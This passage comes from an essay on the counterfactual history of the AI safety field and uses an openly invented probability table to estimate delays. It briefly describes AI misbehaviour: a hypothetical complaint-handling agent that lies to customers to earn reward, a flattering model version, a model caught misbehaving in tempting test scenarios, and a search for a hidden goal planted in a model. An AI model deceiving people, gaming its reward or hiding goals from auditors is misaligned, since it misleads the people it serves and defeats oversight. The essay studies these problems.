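Without Bostrom and FHI as well, the field would have lost more than it first appears. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director of the Cambridge center. Toby Ord, one of FHI's early researchers, and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, a charity whose members give away a tenth of their income. It was important in starting effective altruism, which later paid for much of the field. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI before they helped develop training from human preferences. Russell would still have warned about AI in 2013, but Musk might not have paid anyone to work on the problem.

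The largest counterfactual removes the whole network and its donors. Russell could still have applied for public grants, and engineers would still have run into systems that met their stated goals in unintended ways. But there would have been no Open Philanthropy, no Future of Life Institute, and probably no OpenAI in the form it took. Language models would have reached the public later, so Hinton and Bengio would probably have become alarmed later too.

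### An estimate with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows which of these judgments matter most. List the possible routes in order of date. Let route 1 create a field at date t₁ with probability p₁, route 2 at date t₂ with probability p₂ if route 1 fails, and so on. The expected date is then

t₁p₁ + t₂p₂(1 − p₁) + t₃p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

The last route needs a probability of 1, or the sum would leave out histories in which no field ever forms.

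The inputs below are invented. They describe a world without the Singularity Institute but with everyone else. Delays are measured from 2016, by which time AI safety had become a field.

| Route | Date | Chance of success | Chance that earlier routes failed | Chance that this route starts the field | Delay × chance, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and FHI | 2018 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
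| Russell | 2019 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 0.45 |
| DeepMind | 2021 | 20% | 35% | 7% | 0.35 |
| Researchers alarmed by language models | 2025 | 70% | 28% | 19.6% | 1.76 |
| A disaster, or pressure from governments | 2030 | 100% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.18 |

The expected delay is about 4.7 years, averaged over very different outcomes. There is an even chance that Bostrom starts the field only two years late, and a 28 percent chance that no field forms until 2025 or later.

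Removing Bostrom and FHI too, without changing the other numbers, raises the expected delay to about 7.5 years. If removing the whole network lowers Russell's chance to 20 percent and DeepMind's to 10 percent, and delays each of the last two routes by two years, the expected delay is 10 years, which puts the start of the field in 2026.

The estimated delay depends heavily on the chance assigned to Bostrom. Losing the Institute delays the field by about 3.1 years if that chance is 80 percent and by about 6.4 years if it is 20 percent. Studying what Bostrom would have done without Yudkowsky would therefore improve the estimate more than studying the exact date of a possible disaster.

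The table also treats the routes as independent, the mistake Galton warned against in his remark about hidden sources. Bostrom, Russell and DeepMind's safety team all needed donors or employers who took the subject seriously, and impressive progress in AI would have helped all three. Suppose the world is equally likely to be receptive, with their chances at 90, 50 and 35 percent, or indifferent, with their chances at 10, 10 and 5 percent. The averages are the same as before, but the routes now tend to fail together. The expected delay rises from 4.7 years to 5.6, and the chance that nothing forms before 2025 rises from 28 to 40 percent.

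The answer depends just as much on what "formed" means:

- **A first institute.** The Singularity Institute opened in 2000. FHI would have opened in 2005 anyway, but it made AI a main subject only around 2011, so the delay is about eleven years.
- **A technical agenda.** Russell's broader list of priorities followed the Institute's agenda by only a month, but it drew on the Institute's work, so the delay might have been two or three years.
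- **Papers at machine learning conferences.** These became common only after 2016, when engineers had their own examples of failure and could run experiments. The delay might have been a year or two.

The Institute therefore had its largest lead when there was the least for anyone to build on, and that lead had shrunk by the time ordinary researchers could contribute.

### Would AI have come later too?

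People disagree about when AI itself would have developed without the network, as well as when AI safety would have. Some think AI would have come later and safety much later still. In their scenario, companies start using language models for back-office work around 2025, as one more cloud service, and nobody talks about general intelligence. Companies discover the value of very large models late, when chips are cheap. If the price of computing halves every two years, a company that starts four years late gets four times as much computing for its money and can catch up quickly. By the time safety looks urgent, automated systems already make many of the decisions in logistics and finance.

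The best support for a long delay in safety research is that founders shape their companies. Firms whose founders worried about superintelligence have done much more safety research than most of their rivals. But part of the delay usually comes from assuming that Russell and Hinton would never have worried either, which removing the network would not guarantee. In 1995, Russell was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded.

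Others think the world of 2025 would have looked much the same, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. Kurzweil and Moravec had published their forecasts, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and philosophy students learned about the Turing test. They argue that ambitious engineers would have wanted to build machines that could play Go or hold a conversation anyway, and that Yudkowsky's introductions only helped some of them find money sooner. Skeptics reply that a technology can languish for years when money and excitement go elsewhere, as solar power did in the 1980s.

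This second view is more convincing about AI than about safety. Its proponents generally accept that fewer people would have worked on alignment. As some of them point out, films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already taught the public to fear intelligent machines, but both came out before 2000 and led to no research on controlling such machines.

Others credit Yudkowsky mainly with the field's habits of thought. Without him, they argue, people would still have taken up AI safety, but many would have chased whatever was popular, avoided quarrels with allies, or panicked. People in the network readily criticize one another in public, which is some evidence for this. Karnofsky, for example, published a long attack on the Institute and later directed money to it. But he brought his own standards of evidence from GiveWell, and the forums may have attracted careful people instead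 of making them careful. Members of most communities also think their own group reasons unusually well, which is a reason to discount the claim.

### Whether the network cost more time than it gained

The harshest critics think early advocates made things worse by helping to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, which sped up AI development. If those companies started a race, forming a safety field earlier may not have made up for the harm.

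Both sides need to compare the time researchers gained with the time they lost. Suppose that useful work on control requires capable language models, so earlier years don't help. Suppose also that dangerous AI would arrive ten years after such models without a race, but seven years after them with one. With the network, researchers have seven useful years. Without it, they have ten years minus the time they take to organize. If organizing takes four years, they have six and the network helped slightly, but if it takes two, they have eight and the network did harm.

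The delay would probably have been closer to four years than two. Hinton and Bengio spoke out within about six months of ChatGPT's release, but donors and organizations were ready for them. Even with Tallinn's money and Rees's name, the Cambridge center took three years to bring in its first postdoctoral researchers. The earlier years also had some value, since the 2017 work on human preferences came before capable language models and later helped train them. The critics would still be right if the race took away much more than three years, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

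### Misbehavior as a trigger

How long people take to organize depends on what gets their attention. Public failures of AI systems could have started the field on their own, as the Tuskegee scandal helped to start bioethics. But somebody would have had to notice a failure, connect it with others, and have the time and money to study what they had in common.

Companies tend to fix commercial failures without studying the general problem behind them. If a telephone company rewarded an automated agent for closing complaints, the agent might learn to tell customers that an engineer had already visited and found no fault. Customers would protest, the company would apologize, and its engineers would change the reward. They would have met the problem that Wiener described in 1960, but they would have no reason to read him. OpenAI likewise did not need safety researchers in order to withdraw its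 flattering version of GPT-4o.

More worrying behavior may stay hidden unless somebody looks for it. The tests that Kutasov and colleagues published in 2026 caught a Claude model misbehaving because researchers who already expected the problem had invented situations to tempt it. In another exercise, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. A team that could only send the model messages failed to find the goal, and teams that could examine its training data and inner workings had a much better chance.

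Public misbehavior by AI models would probably have produced a field of product reliability fairly soon. Research on models that hide their goals, or behave well only when someone is watching, would have had to wait for a theorist who worried about those problems or for an incident too serious to fix with a patch. Such an incident would quickly bring in governments and money, but researchers would be starting their work on systems that had already done great harm.

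### A worse field or a different one

Past interruptions of science give some idea of what a later field would have contained. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides stopped reading each other's journals, and the topics they studied diverged more each year. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for much longer. Afterwards, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet renewed contact did not obviously transform the quality of American mathematics. Clancy infers that the main body of human knowledge is fairly robust, but the particular lines of research that extend from it are not.

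Some parts of AI safety would probably have developed no matter who started the field. Engineers ran into machines that satisfied their goals in unintended ways, computer scientists in France were already working on training from human judgments, and Good had described a version of the off-switch problem in 1970. The Institute's work on decision theory and on how a machine could trust its successors seems less inevitable. A field that grew out of machine learning would probably have skipped that work, with little effect on the methods that companies use today.

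The main loss would have been in ideas that fall between the field's foundations and its finer details. In 2010 it was hard to see why anyone should study whether a machine might resist correction or deceive its testers, and commercial pressure would not have made the reason much clearer. Such ideas are easily missed or delayed, and the network studied them for more than a decade before models were capable enough to make them practical.

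A few people draw the opposite lesson from that attention. Language models learn from text, and the network has put many descriptions of AI systems and people as enemies on the internet. Models trained on friendlier text might be easier to cooperate with. This is possible, but without the network the models would still have been trained on a century of science fiction about robots that kill people, and on far fewer essays about how to avoid building them.
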